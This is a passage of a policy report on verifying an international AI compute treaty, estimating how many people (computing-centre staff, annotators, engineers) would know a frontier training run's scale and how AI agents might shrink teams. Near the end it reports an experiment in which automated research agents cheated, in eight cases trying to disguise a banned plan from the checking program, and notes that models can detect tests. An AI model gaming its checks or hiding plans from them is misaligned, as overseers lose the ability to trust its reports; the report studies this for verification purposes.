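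The 102 names listed for Apertus include only some of the people from the computing centre, CSCS, and its suppliers who worked on it. The engineering paper names five others: one from CSCS, one from Nvidia and three from HPE, which built the machine. With the 15 CSCS staff on the Apertus list, that makes at least 20 people. The true number is higher, since an engineer could fix a fault without becoming an author of either report.

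K2-Horizon's team also shared its machines with other work, and its training jobs had their own priority rules. Sharing therefore also happens outside national computing centres, but at those centres the other users are more likely to come from different institutions.

Inspectors should include public supercomputers in their search. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that their run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips once everything was set up. At that rate, the same chips would reach the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 13 days. Other users would notice the lost capacity, but scientific centres often run large jobs, so two weeks of heavy use would not look unusual by itself.

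Alps is far too small for a frontier run, because a run the size of Grok-3 would take more than six years even on all its chips. A state that wanted to match the leading companies would need a much larger machine, and would probably build one for the purpose or use a company's. That machine might have no other users, so the number of witnesses at Alps is a poor guide to the number at a frontier-scale project. Builders, electricity suppliers and the new site's operators would partly replace those witnesses.

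### Recruiting a team or taking one over

South Korea plans a separate frontier programme from March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), to go further than its sovereign model competition has. The original target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, but the government has acknowledged that rapid progress elsewhere has changed the situation (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

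Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won will go to 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won to training data. These two items account for the whole budget. Participating companies must match the state's investment and will presumably also provide most of the staff.

Even this would leave Korea behind the American companies. If each new chip does four times the work of a B200, which is a guess, and the programme uses them as efficiently as SK Telecom planned to, six months on all 10,000 would give about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three quarters of what Grok-3 used in early 2025. The stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, so the government may not expect to catch the American companies.

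The South Korean ministry will choose the developer by tender. Single companies, consortia and companies set up for the purpose can all apply, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), which cites Reuters. A new company could combine people from several existing teams, though they would have to learn to work together on one model. None of these options requires the ministry to recruit its own researchers.

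Governments would find it hard to recruit directly. OpenAI's British staff cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, and few governments could pay hundreds of civil servants that much. Officials may also struggle to tell which team is best. In the second round of the Korean competition, the government eliminated Motif Technologies even though it had the top score on an independent index of model ability, 47 against 37 for the next best. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the ministry defended its scoring, and it may have had good reasons to value other things. But the science minister has said that the evaluation system lags behind global standards.

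Universities are a cheaper source of people, as Switzerland shows, and could probably staff a run near the treaty's limit. It is much less clear whether they could staff a run hundreds of times larger, since nobody has tried. LG's experience suggests that scaling up is difficult even for a company. After LG greatly enlarged its model for the second round, a co-head of its laboratory admitted that the improvement might look modest and called the step a necessary technical test.

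For a run at frontier scale, a state would therefore do better to take over an existing team, by contract, purchase or force of law. It would get people who had already trained such a model, along with their software and probably their machines. The best estimates of the team's size are then the company figures of about 415 people working at one time on a main model at OpenAI, or about 220 at DeepSeek. The 94 names for K2-Horizon would be too low an estimate.

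The US government can't simply order such a team to continue. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government orders first, but it exempts employment contracts. Engineers who objected could resign, and they would leave knowing what the government had asked for. China has more ways to pressure staff, and the reported travel limits at DeepSeek suggest it is willing to use some of them.

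Inspectors would also notice a takeover more easily than a new team of unknown people. At a company that publishes contributor lists, they would already know most of the team's names. If a hundred of those people stopped publishing and their company stopped releasing models, inspectors would have good reason to ask where they had gone. The evidence would be weaker if the state took only part of a team, because people often leave AI companies.

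The United States and China are the countries most able to run a government project to train a frontier model, but there seem to be no published staff figures for such a project in either country. Estimates for them therefore have to be based on their companies and on the smaller government programmes of other countries.

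## Adding the data annotators and other contractors

In 2022, about 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Leading developers now buy this kind of work from outside companies, the largest of which have tens of thousands of contractors each. These contractors far outnumber the researchers and engineers on a training run, but hardly any of them can learn how much computing the run uses.

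### What the work involves

Annotators still write and rank answers, as the InstructGPT contractors did. Some also test chatbots for harmful output by coaxing them into false or toxic replies, and then write better ones.

Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of these workers for *你可能會是下個目標* (originally *You Could Be Next*), a feature for The Verge and *New York Magazine*. Dzieza reports that grading of this kind produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code works, which lets a model improve by trial and error. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write similarly exact tests for other kinds of work.

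For *DAYJOB* (2026), Surge AI, one of the largest vendors, built 50 simulated tax cases containing 1,789 files. In one case, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly found that either date would qualify her for a tax break, but did not warn her that she would lose it if the sale was delayed past about the end of August 2027. Someone who knows tax law has to spot an omission like that before a test can check for it.

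A management consulting task shows how work passes between a lab and its contractors. The lab orders data from a vendor such as Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023. Mercor gives the project a code name and recruits consultants, who interview with an AI, sign a contract, go through a background check and install monitoring software. One team then plays the staff of an imaginary firm for several days and writes a hundred or more documents, for instance about a mining company considering a move into data centres. Another team uses the documents to find a request the model can't handle. It also writes the ideal answer and a rubric, a checklist for grading any answer. Other workers may review the result.

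The vendor delivers all this to the lab, where the model attempts the request many times. A grader, often another model, scores each attempt against the rubric, and reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The consultants don't see this stage and may never find out whether the lab used their task.

Some vendors recreate an office's software as well as its documents. Mercor bought one of them, Deeptune, in 2026. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) says Deeptune's team had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) describes a Paris company that licenses corporate data and builds similar environments.

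### How many people do it

Published headcounts vary enormously because vendors count different things.

| Group | People | What the figure counts | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | about 30,000 | Professionals working in a given week | $614 million, first half of 2026 |
| Surge AI | about 50,000 | All contractors | $1.2 billion, 2024 |
| Scale AI | over 700,000 | Graduates the company says it can call on | $870 million, 2024 |
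| Turing | – | – | – |
| xAI's in-house tutors | over 500 | People xAI dismissed in September 2025 | – |
| Google's contracted raters | – | – | – |
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 40 | Contractors on one project | – |

Dzieza's headcounts for Mercor and Scale come from the companies. Surge's headcount and revenue are estimates from Sacra's *Surge AI*, a profile for investors. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion, which is plausible but less well supported. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives Scale's revenue and reports that Surge gained customers after Meta bought into Scale for $14.3 billion.

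Turing is probably much smaller than Surge. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives valuations of $2.2 billion for Turing and $25 billion for Surge. The xAI figure, from a November 2025 Business Insider article, is only a lower bound on the size of the group before the cuts. xAI wanted to replace generalists with better-paid specialists. The number of raters working for Google through contractors is uncertain.

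Mercor's revenue and pay figures suggest that its contractors do the equivalent of about 4,100 full-time jobs. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports from a financial document that 91% of the $614 million came from developers of foundation models, and that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Contractors therefore received roughly $410 million in 26 weeks, or $15.7 million a week. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, put the average pay at $95 an hour in 2025. At that rate, contractors would have worked about 166,000 hours a week, an average of five and a half hours for each of the 30,000 people who work in a typical week.

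The average pay may well be lower. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes the top of the market, while a large Mercor project for Meta paid $21 an hour. At an average of $50 an hour, the work would equal about 7,900 full-time jobs. Either way, most of these people work part-time.

The largest headcounts are useless for this purpose. Foody writes of more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If they had shared the $410 million equally, each would have received about $80 for six months, so most of the five million must only have registered. Adding the vendors' headcounts together would also count some people more than once. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in an essay excerpted by Longreads that she was on seven projects for four platforms between February and April 2026.

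Even so, we can roughly estimate the number for one lab. Mercor's weekly workers and Surge's contractors total about 80,000 people, and Sacra says about 12 frontier labs account for most of Surge's growth. An even split would give each lab nearly 7,000 people, and the biggest buyers would have more. This is plausible, because one Mercor project for Meta employed about 5,000. By comparison, the estimate for OpenAI's concurrent technical team was about 415.

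### What the workers can see

Most annotators don't know whose model they are improving. Dzieza describes code names as standard practice, and managers refer to the customer only as "the client". Workers who learn the customer's identity are not allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in some field for a top AI lab. Workers are so afraid of breaking these rules that they invent code names for the code names on public forums.

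Clients' names often get out despite the secrecy. The people on Mercor's 5,000-person project were tagging videos from Instagram, which Meta owns, and at least some knew that Meta was the customer. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes a reporter who had also worked for Meta. But even when the client is known, it is hard to link contractors to a particular run, because a company like Meta trains many models and all of them may need data.

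Annotators learn more about a model's abilities. Someone whose job is to find requests the model can't handle will soon know what it does well and where it fails. One worker told Dzieza that finding such requests was really hard, and it presumably gets harder as models improve. An expert who tests several unreleased models over a year could probably tell if one of them was much better than anything on the market.

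However, a model's ability is a poor guide to its scale. Even Epoch AI's estimates from published test scores are imprecise. An annotator who sees the model's answers in only one field would do much worse, and might not be able to tell a large model from a small, well-trained one. Workers also can't easily tell how big their project is. Those who built the imaginary firms guessed from team names like "Management Consulting World No. 133" that hundreds or thousands of others were doing the same work. A project that size would suggest a rich client, but would not show how many chips the client had.

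The vendor's managers know more, including who the client is, what data it wants, how much and by when. But there are few of them. Surge has about 130 employees for its 50,000 contractors, according to Sacra, and only some of those employees would deal with any one lab. The managers can tell that a lab is preparing a major release, and perhaps which skills it cares about. The lab has little reason to tell them how much compute it used for pretraining, because they don't need to know that to write rubrics.

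### Leaks from the vendors

The most serious known breach hit Mercor in March 2026. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ then published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

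Most of the other details are less certain. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) attributes the figure of about four terabytes of stolen data to Lapsus$ itself. Drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the total into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. According to a lawsuit, the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud.

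For a treaty, the clients' information matters more than the contractors' identities. The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed how several labs select data and instruct annotators, as well as parts of their training strategies. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that it also revealed customers' secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor over the breach, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still treated Meta as a lost customer in July. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

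None of these accounts lists training FLOP or chip numbers among the exposed material. This is weak evidence that vendors don't hold such figures, since nobody has published a full inventory. Vendors do hold records that link code names to clients and show how many people worked on each project. At Mercor, monitoring software also tracks working time to the second. Inspectors who suspected a lab would therefore probably learn more from one vendor's records than from interviewing a thousand of its contractors.

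Contractors also leak deliberately. People on the Meta project told Business Insider its code name, Musen, and its size, and the reporters saw an internal email that ended the work. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* summarises the article and notes that Mercor called the information inaccurate but didn't say which part. Dzieza's interviewees talked despite their confidentiality agreements, mostly under pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

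Bad treatment probably encourages these workers to talk. Mercor ended Musen early, then offered the workers the same job under a new name at $16 an hour instead of $21. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA (a union at Google's parent company) and the campaign group TechEquity, describes low pay, time pressure and sudden loss of work among American data workers more generally. People with short contracts and such complaints have less to lose by talking than a well-paid engineer does. So far they have mostly revealed details of their pay and conditions, which they know at first hand.

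### Whether a run could do without them

A run would normally break the proposed treaty during pretraining, which requires almost no annotators. Almost all of DeepSeek-V3's computing went into pretraining, for example, so a forbidden run could be nearly complete before the developer gave annotators any work.

Post-training can also use far fewer people than the leading labs employ. In early 2025, DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by rewarding answers that a program had checked as correct, with no human-written examples in post-training. The model became very good at mathematics and programming, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek added worked examples when it trained R1, the version meant for users.

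Models can also replace some human judgement, as the Qwen team's automatic labelling shows. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) described a method in which a model judged which of two answers was less harmful, although people still judged which was more helpful.

DeepSeek trained V3.2 partly on data from its own specialist models, which suggests that AI-generated data is safe enough to be worthwhile when used carefully. The usual objection is that models get worse when they train on other models' output. Data vendors forbid their workers to use AI for this reason, but one of Dzieza's interviewees asked two chatbots for help when her deadlines became too short, so some of what labs buy as human expertise is already partly AI-generated.

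The labs' spending suggests otherwise. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier, long after these substitutes became available. Labs presumably would not pay lawyers hundreds of dollars an hour for work a program could do. Experts still seem to add a lot for tasks like tax advice or consulting, where no program can check whether the answer is good. But this spending shows what a company pays to have the best product for office work. A government might want a secret model for something else, such as programming or mathematics, where automatic checks work well.

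Chinese labs may be a better guide to the minimum. The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* puts the Chinese data company's orders at $30 million, about 5% of Mercor's revenue for half a year. Chinese developers may use other vendors or their own staff, so one company's orders don't show their total spending. But DeepSeek named only 31 annotators for V3, close to the 40 for InstructGPT, and V3 was a strong model when it came out. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants Chinese developers as customers, so the Chinese market may also be about to grow. If Mercor succeeds, some people outside China will know what data those developers are buying.

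On this evidence, a frontier run could do without a large annotation workforce. A few dozen annotators, or the technical staff themselves, could write enough examples to train the model to follow instructions, though it would probably be weaker at professional work and less pleasant to use.

### Who belongs in the count

Annotators, experts who write rubrics, people who build simulated offices, and outside testers who only use the model should add nobody to the count of people who know the scale, unless a lab tells them, which is unlikely. At a leading lab with several vendors, perhaps ten managers at those vendors might hear enough about the lab's plans to guess the scale, but this number is a guess and could quite possibly be zero. Contractors who install or operate the chips are in a very different position and should be counted with the infrastructure staff.

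Many more people could notice that some model is being trained. For a leading commercial lab, the number is around 7,000 in a typical week and could exceed 10,000 over a whole run, because projects end and workers change often. For a run near the treaty's limit by a developer like DeepSeek, the number might be between 30 and a few hundred, or zero if the developer relied entirely on automatic checks and its own staff.

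Annotators and other contractors could seldom report a violation by themselves. The draft agreement would still allow limited further training of existing models, so annotators would have plenty of permitted work, and a forbidden project's tasks could look much the same. An expert might notice a model that was clearly better than any the agreement allowed. The expert would then report a vendor and a code name, and inspectors would have to get the client's name from the vendor.

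## Allowing for work done by AI agents

The people credited on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 did most of the work by hand. Labs have since given much of it to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing a program or running an experiment. A contributor list from 2024 may therefore overstate how many people the same run would need now. But so far, labs seem to have used agents mainly to get more done with the staff they have.

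### What agents do in a training run

The best figures are for code. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude now writes over 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Progress doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to code. According to the website VibeCodeHQ, Anthropic polled 130 of its staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that its most capable model let them produce about four times as much. This self-assessment could easily be too high.

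Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that the average speedup rose from 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4x speedup. The task resembles the low-level engineering in pretraining, but it uses a small model and doesn't involve the hardware failures and communication problems that come with thousands of chips.

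Agents also help when something goes wrong. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code* describes sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked moments just before a researcher took a wrong turn and asked newer models what to do next. A separate Claude model preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, to the researcher's 64% of the time. The test favours the AI because every example comes just before a human mistake.

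There is no similar measurement for data preparation. Agents can probably write most of the code for cleaning web text, while people decide which data to keep.

People still choose what to build and which ideas deserve an expensive trial, and someone has to replace broken chips and arrange the electricity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not yet reached the point where an AI system can design and develop its own successor alone.

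### Two large rewrites

The clearest evidence on team size comes from ordinary software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests after 11 days.

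Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, agents cut the working time about a hundredfold. The true saving was smaller, because the 11 days exclude later security reviews and the repair of 19 known faults that the port introduced. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had a reason to present its model well. But the port does work, and Anthropic's own coding tool has run on it since June.

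GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent was larger and took longer. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises an account by Stephen Toub, who led the project. The rewrite produced over 800,000 lines of code. Toub estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, and that it took about three weeks of his own time.

GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the software to other programs. The reviewers therefore knew about the project too. The team made the change in 128 steps, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). An inspector should therefore be as careful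 with a claim that one person did a job as with a list of 3,000 names.

| Job | People leading the work | Time | Cost of AI use | Estimate without agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 1 | 11 days | $165,000 | 3 engineers, about a year |
| GitHub Copilot's agent software | 1, with a team reviewing | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | A team, one or two years |
| Shopify's Shop app | 6 | 12 weeks | – | – |
| New internal software at OpenAI | 3 | 5 months | – | – |

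Rewrites suit agents unusually well. As Engineer's Codex explains, the old program specifies what the new one has to do, though agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Bun's tests also made over a million checks, so the agents found out quickly whether their code worked.

A run that copies a published model also has something like a specification, but no set of tests can show in advance that the finished model will be good. A mistake in the data or the training settings may show up only after weeks of training on thousands of chips, and small trials don't always reveal it. The rewrites are therefore good evidence about the software for a run, such as the programs that clean data or divide a model across chips, but much weaker evidence about the decisions behind a run and the operation of the cluster.

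The OpenAI project shows that agents can also write software without an earlier version to copy. OpenAI started from an empty repository, and three engineers directed its Codex agent to write about a million lines of code. OpenAI measured success by the roughly 1,500 sets of changes the team accepted, a count that doesn't show how good the software was.

### Agents as alignment researchers

Post-training involves more trial and error than a rewrite. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work. Five agents at a time tried to reduce one fault, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result and rejected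 methods that damaged the model's general ability. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

For comparison, 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

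Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts. The agents' advantage was that they could make so many attempts cheaply. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction.

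Much of the work on Tülu 3, Ai2's post-training project, was this sort of search, and a few people with agents could probably now do a large part of it. However, the method only works where there are tests that measure the faults properly, and people still had to choose the ten faults, check the tests, and write the rules for the agents.

The trials also used very little compute. About half a million of them would add up to the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit, so the agents never faced the engineering problems of a long pretraining run.

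A further experiment used a model closer to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The test covered the same ten faults, so the result doesn't show that an agent could do the rest of post-training, such as teaching a model to program or use tools.

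### More work or a smaller team

There is no clear sign that agents have led labs to employ fewer researchers and engineers. Anthropic's total staff grew quickly over the summer of 2026, when Claude was already writing most of the company's code. About half of OpenAI's vacancies at that time were technical, and DeepSeek credited more researchers and engineers on V4 than on V3.2. But a lab could be hiring engineers for its products while the team that trains its models stays the same size or shrinks.

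The rewrites suggest why hiring might continue. Sumner would never have attempted the port without agents, so they did not replace three engineers. Toub (2026) likewise writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before. A lab competing for the best model has a long list of experiments it would like to run, so it can use agents to run more of them and still keep everyone busy.

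A secret project near the treaty's limit could instead have a fixed target, and then agents might let a smaller team do the same work. If agents make a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the team needed falls to (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its former size.

DeepSeek-V2, which used almost exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, had up to about 85 technical people working on it at one time. If agents made 70% of the work four times faster, the team would shrink to about 40 people, or 48% of its size. The 70% is a guess, and the fourfold speedup is what Anthropic's staff estimated for their own work. If agents did that 70% instantly, the team would still need about 25 people. If they made all of the work four times faster, it would need about 21.

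Halving the team is therefore a reasonable allowance for agents in late 2026, though the reduction could range from nothing to three quarters. Combining this in full with the tenfold saving that Lambert suggests for repeating documented work would count part of the saving twice, because copying a known method and using agents both reduce the effort of finding out what works.

### What this means for detection

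A smaller team would find it easier to keep a run secret. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting the run, the chance that nobody reports it rises from 43% with 85 people to 67% with 40. But the number of people who know the run's scale may fall by less than half. Agents probably replace routine programming and data work first, and many of the people who do that work wouldn't have known the scale. The people who remain supervise more of the project, so they see more of it.

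Scher also writes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, but that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. At laboratories that have declared their work, inspectors could use software to review the code and search what the models write for signs of forbidden research. This works only on chips that the inspectors already monitor.

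The number of insiders could eventually become very small. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Scher argues that once models are good enough at AI research, a project needs only computing power, not human experts. The remaining insiders would mainly be the people who ordered the project, paid for it or ran the data centre. Before AI reaches that stage, Anthropic wants there to be a way to verify a global pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

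### Models that refuse to break a treaty

Scher and Thiergart propose that developers design AI systems to follow agreed principles, including refusing to violate international agreements. An agent asked to prepare an illegal training run would then decline, much as an engineer might. If every capable model did this, people would have to do more of the work on a secret project, so it would need a larger team.

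A model that refuses to help would be less useful to inspectors than a human witness, because its refusal doesn't tell anyone outside the project what is happening. Copies of a model also share the same training, so they don't count as independent insiders. If one copy fails to recognise a forbidden task, the others will probably fail too.

Agents can't easily tell whether a task belongs to an illegal training run, partly because they often see very little of the project. Some of Sumner's reviewing agents saw only the changes to the code, and the agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues began each attempt in a new session, with notes from earlier ones. A request to remove duplicate web pages also looks the same in a legal run and an illegal one. A model that refused every suspicious request would obstruct a lot of permitted work.

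The training may also fail to hold. Reviewers in the same experiment confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most were harmless repeats aimed at a lucky score, but in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the program that checked it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that reliable refusal was probably feasible for the systems of that time after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for future ones. In 2026, Scher still found that such training had serious robustness problems.

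Inspectors would have to confirm that a model refuses, and that the model they tested is the one in use. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence. To confirm that the tested model is the one in use, inspectors could rely on secure areas inside chips that run only code both sides have approved, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. The success with 2,400 examples shows how little data can change a model's behaviour, so a test result would be out of date as soon as anyone trained the model further.

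Scher also considers keeping models from becoming good at AI research at all, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. But nobody can yet establish a reliable upper limit on what a model can do, and today's agents already do much of this work. Scher expects company security would probably not stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model that can do it. Refusal training could therefore make violations harder at companies that cooperate with inspectors, but inspectors could not count on it in a state's secret project.

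## Finding the roles that see the full scale of a run

An engineer can work out the size of a training run from two or three ordinary facts, such as how many chips it uses and how long they have been running. The people who know the scale therefore include the few who approve the budget and everyone whose job gives them enough of those facts.

### Two formulas for the total

The total can be calculated from the model and its data:

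FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more. In models such as DeepSeek's, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

It can also be calculated from the machines:

FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

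Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its largest model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The token formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. On 16,384 H100s, Meta got 400 trillion operations per second from each chip, or 41% of the peak. At that speed, the run would take 67 days by the hardware formula, or about 75 days if 10% of the time is lost to interruptions. This is consistent with Meta's failure log, which covers 54 days of the pretraining.

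DeepSeek-V3 is a better test because DeepSeek reports the chip time. The token formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as before. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. If each chip ran as fast as Meta's, at 400 trillion operations per second, the total would be 2.664 million × 3,600 × 400 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 17% above the token formula's result. The two formulas agree exactly if each chip averaged 343 trillion operations per second, a believable utilisation of about 35% of the roughly 990 trillion peak.

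An error of 17% rarely matters for the draft treaty, because frontier runs are far above its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At these speeds, Meta's cluster would pass the limit in under two days and DeepSeek's in about 16 days. To tell that a run was over the limit, someone at Meta would only need to know that one job had used all those chips over a weekend. The error would matter for a run like DeepSeek-V2, which used almost exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, because an engineer with rough figures couldn't tell which side of the limit it was on.

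The token formula covers only pretraining, which until recently accounted for nearly all of the computing in a run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost OpenAI around $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Post-training's share has since grown. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported using ten times more computing for reinforcement learning than before. Pretraining staff may therefore underestimate the total for a newer model, though what they see would usually be enough to show a violation.

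### The groups behind GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the most detailed published list of this kind. It's old, but OpenAI's later lists use much broader headings. The table matches the report's headings to the roles in a run. Many people appear in more than one row.

| Role | Names for GPT-4 | What the work shows | Could the developer limit the view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining leads | 18 | Everything | No |
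| Scaling-law researchers | 2 | Parameters, tokens and the total | Only for those who run small trials |
| Distributed training engineers | 14 | Parameters, chips, speed, usually tokens | Hardly |
| On-call staff | 24 | Chips, speed, time | Partly |
| Cluster and network engineers | 10, plus 8 for hardware correctness | Chips, speed, time | Partly, if the run uses several sites |
| Storage engineers | – | File sizes, which hint at parameters and tokens | Yes |
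| Data staff | 36 | Tokens | Yes, for most |
| Evaluation staff | 21 | Abilities, sometimes prediction error | Yes, for most |
| Compute allocation | 2 | Chips and time | No |
| Contracting and finance | 6 | Cost | Yes |

The scaling-law row includes only the two leads for capability prediction, and the evaluation row includes only the people who tested general abilities. Another 15 people worked on optimisation and architecture, and they would normally see the number of parameters.

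The seven pretraining headings have 125 entries but only 68 different people. Of these, 26 appear under data and no other pretraining heading, though two of them are also listed under legal work. That leaves 42 people in the groups most likely to know the scale of the run. Eight of them are listed only under cluster scaling and seven only under optimisation and architecture, so it is less certain that these 15 knew it. The other 27 were leads, looked after the run, or did both.

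OpenAI calls the on-call work for GPT-4 "training run babysitting". The people listed for it included all 14 distributed training engineers, all eight people under hardware correctness, and 15 of the 18 leads. So most of the people who watched GPT-4 train had also built the system. Hiding the run's scale on their screens would have achieved little, because they already knew it from their other work. An inspector with time for only a few interviews should start with the people on the on-call rota.

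### Leads and scaling researchers

The leads choose the model's size, the amount of data and the length of the run, so they know every term in both formulas. GPT-4's 18 leads included people responsible for the supercomputer, training speed and data. Their choices depend on each other, because more parameters mean fewer tokens for the same computing budget, and a slower cluster means fewer of both. This would make it hard for a single overall lead to hold all the figures and give each of the others only a part, though it is possible in principle.

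Scaling researchers help make that choice. They train small models, measure how performance improves with computing power, and extend the trend to the full run. Meta's trials used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each, so the largest used less than a three-thousandth of the full run's total. The draft treaty requires reports only for runs of at least 10²² FLOP, so someone who ran only these trials might never see a run that had to be reported. But whoever extended the trend to the full run had to know its computing budget. For Meta's budget, the trend suggested a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta used.

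A researcher who has seen a lab's trials can also estimate the final run's total compute from very little information. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report on a 2026 reasoning model, describes a "scaling ladder" of eight models of increasing size. Trials of new architectures mostly use 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, while the main run typically uses 500 to 1,000. Anyone who knew the main run's ratio and the final model's 34.7 billion active parameters would estimate between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The main pretraining phase used 30 trillion tokens, so the token formula gives 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within that range.

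### Engineers who divide the model across chips

Distributed training engineers can calculate the number of chips in a run from their own settings. Meta split each layer of Llama across 8 chips and the sequence of layers across 16 groups, and ran 128 copies of this arrangement on different text, which makes 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. The engineers also measure the speed of each chip, because their job is to raise it.

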